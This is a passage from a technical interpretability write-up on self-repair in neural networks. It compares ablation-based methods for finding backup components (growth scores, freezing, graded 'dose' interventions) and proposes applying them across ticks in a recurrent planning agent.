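| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best other method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of each head's effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
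| Growth in that effect | 0.941 |

Even with an AUC of 0.941, some other heads rank near the top of the list. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top ranks, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best method using only the intact model.

A control shows that the result depends on which heads the researchers remove. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose 16 that did similar damage at similar depths in the network. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. A researcher could run a similar control in the DRC by ablating other channels that affect the next move as much as the primary path channels do.

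Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found were responsible for the repair. After removing the primary heads, they froze the outputs of the eight top-ranked candidates at their values from the intact run, so that the candidates couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

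Using both freezing and ablation on a second channel can show where a recurrent agent's recovery comes from. If ablating the channel stops recovery but freezing it at its undisturbed values does not, the channel already held a copy of the lost information. If freezing it also stops recovery, the repair depends on how the channel responds to the loss.

Evidence for the method is weaker beyond this task. The growth score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

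### Ticks as the units of co-ablation

Gong and colleagues apply their method to attention heads in transformers that run each layer once. Extending it to ticks would mean treating each channel at each tick as a separate unit, so L1H17 at ticks 4 and 5 would count as two units. The researcher would ablate a channel at one tick and then measure which units at that tick or later become more important for the planned push.

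In the earlier example of three ticks, any one of which was enough, the importance of the second tick grows by 0.081 if the first is removed, and by 0.891 if the first and third are both removed. A real backup can therefore look minor if the primary set removed is too small.

A backup that spans several ticks causes the same difficulty. If channel B holds the plan at ticks 5, 6 and 7, ablating it at tick 5 alone will show little growth, because B can recover by tick 6. Using whole windows as candidates, such as B at every tick from 5 until the readout, avoids this and takes fewer runs. Over nine ticks, the DRC's 96 channels give 864 single-tick units. With one of them as the primary set at the first tick, scoring the other 863 takes 1,728 runs per level, compared with 194 when each channel is scored as one window.

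If the largest growth comes from the primary channel itself at later ticks, the network is rewriting that channel after the ablation, and the recovery depends on the rewritten value. The researcher can look for growth in other channels just before the rewriting to find what supplies that value. If no channel shows growth but the plan still returns, the board is the most likely source, and the researcher can test this by withholding or swapping the board.

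### Compensation that was already there

Some apparent self-repair may not be a reaction to the ablation. Much of the evidence comes from language models, where McGrath and colleagues named the compensation for an ablated layer the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed some of this compensation to normalisation, which rescales the remaining activations when a component is missing. They attributed some of the rest to a few neurons that normally oppose the ablated component. They found the effect noisy and doubted that it had a single explanation.

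Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components of the intact network already work against others, and that ablating a component also ends the opposition to it. Suppose channel C adds 1 to the score of a planned push, and channel B always subtracts 0.4 times whatever C adds, so the score is 0.6. Ablating C raises B's contribution from −0.4 to 0, and the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1. B seems to compensate, although it is still following the same rule. This is a partial form of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues described in their toy model.

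The meaning of a small ablation effect depends on which explanation is right. If B always opposes C, 0.6 correctly measures what C contributes in the intact network, because B cancels the rest. If B switches on only when C is missing, C contributes the full 1 in normal runs, and the ablation underestimates that contribution.

A single ablation can't distinguish the two, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength of the intervention. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, in which a component has the values *a* and *a*′ with midpoint *m*. In the run where it would normally be *a*, they set it to

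$$v = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a' - a)$$

The dose λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the component favours neither answer, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite prompt. Ordinary ablation does not control the dose. For example, if the component's value is 1.2 in the normal run and 0.8 on the opposite prompt, setting it to zero gives a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 produced by swapping in the opposite prompt's value.

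In an invented example, channel B supports the planned push by 0.4 for reasons unrelated to C, and C's normal activity cancels this support. A different channel switches on, adding 0.4, once the dose falls below 0.25. Their contributions to the score would be:

| Dose to C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing opposition | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

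If a researcher compares only the normal run with a dose of 0, the two backups look identical, and both appear inactive until the ablation. Results at intermediate doses show how they differ.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

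On the GPT-2 task that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all in opposition. This doesn't contradict the growth scores or the freezing experiment, because freezing a head at its normal output also preserves its opposition. Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the backups were already partly active, since together they contributed 0.57 to the margin before the ablation and 1.68 after it. Their contribution also grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the primary heads.

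The case for a single explanation is still incomplete. The main experiments cover one kind of question and one answer word, and the researchers chose components whose outputs relate to truth or falsity. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't follow the line. The two intermediate doses can rule out an abrupt switch between the tested values, but not every smooth curve.

### The dose test across ticks

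In a recurrent agent, the dose test would need to track the response over time. A version for the DRC, which nobody appears to have run, could use pairs of boards on which the agent plans different pushes from the same square:

1. At tick *k*, set channel C to each of the five doses, using its values from the two runs.
2. At tick *k* + 1, measure how much the suspected backup B supports the planned push. To do this, replace B with its value from the paired run, in which C has received the corresponding dose, and record how far the push's score falls.
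3. Repeat the measurement at later ticks, and repeat the whole test from other starting ticks.

If B's contribution changes linearly with the dose, starting from the smallest dose, B always opposes C. If it stays flat and then rises sharply, B switches on only when C is weak enough. The result one tick after the dose is the most informative, because by later ticks the change has passed through the DRC's gates several times, and even a slight nonlinearity in each update can compound into something that looks like a switch.

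Inhibition already present before an ablation can hinder recovery. The DRC's short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, so ablating "down" at a square removes its inhibition of "right" there, and "right" rises. A researcher could mistake this rise for a reaction to the damage, but it follows from the existing inhibition and makes the original plan harder to restore.

A nonlinear response also doesn't prove that the network has a special repair mechanism. The gating in mice is nonlinear, since each hemisphere follows the other more closely when its own choice signal is weak, yet Chen and colleagues detected it in trials without silencing. To test whether a nonlinear response in the DRC is part of normal planning, a researcher could check whether B responds the same way when C happens to be weak in an undisturbed run.
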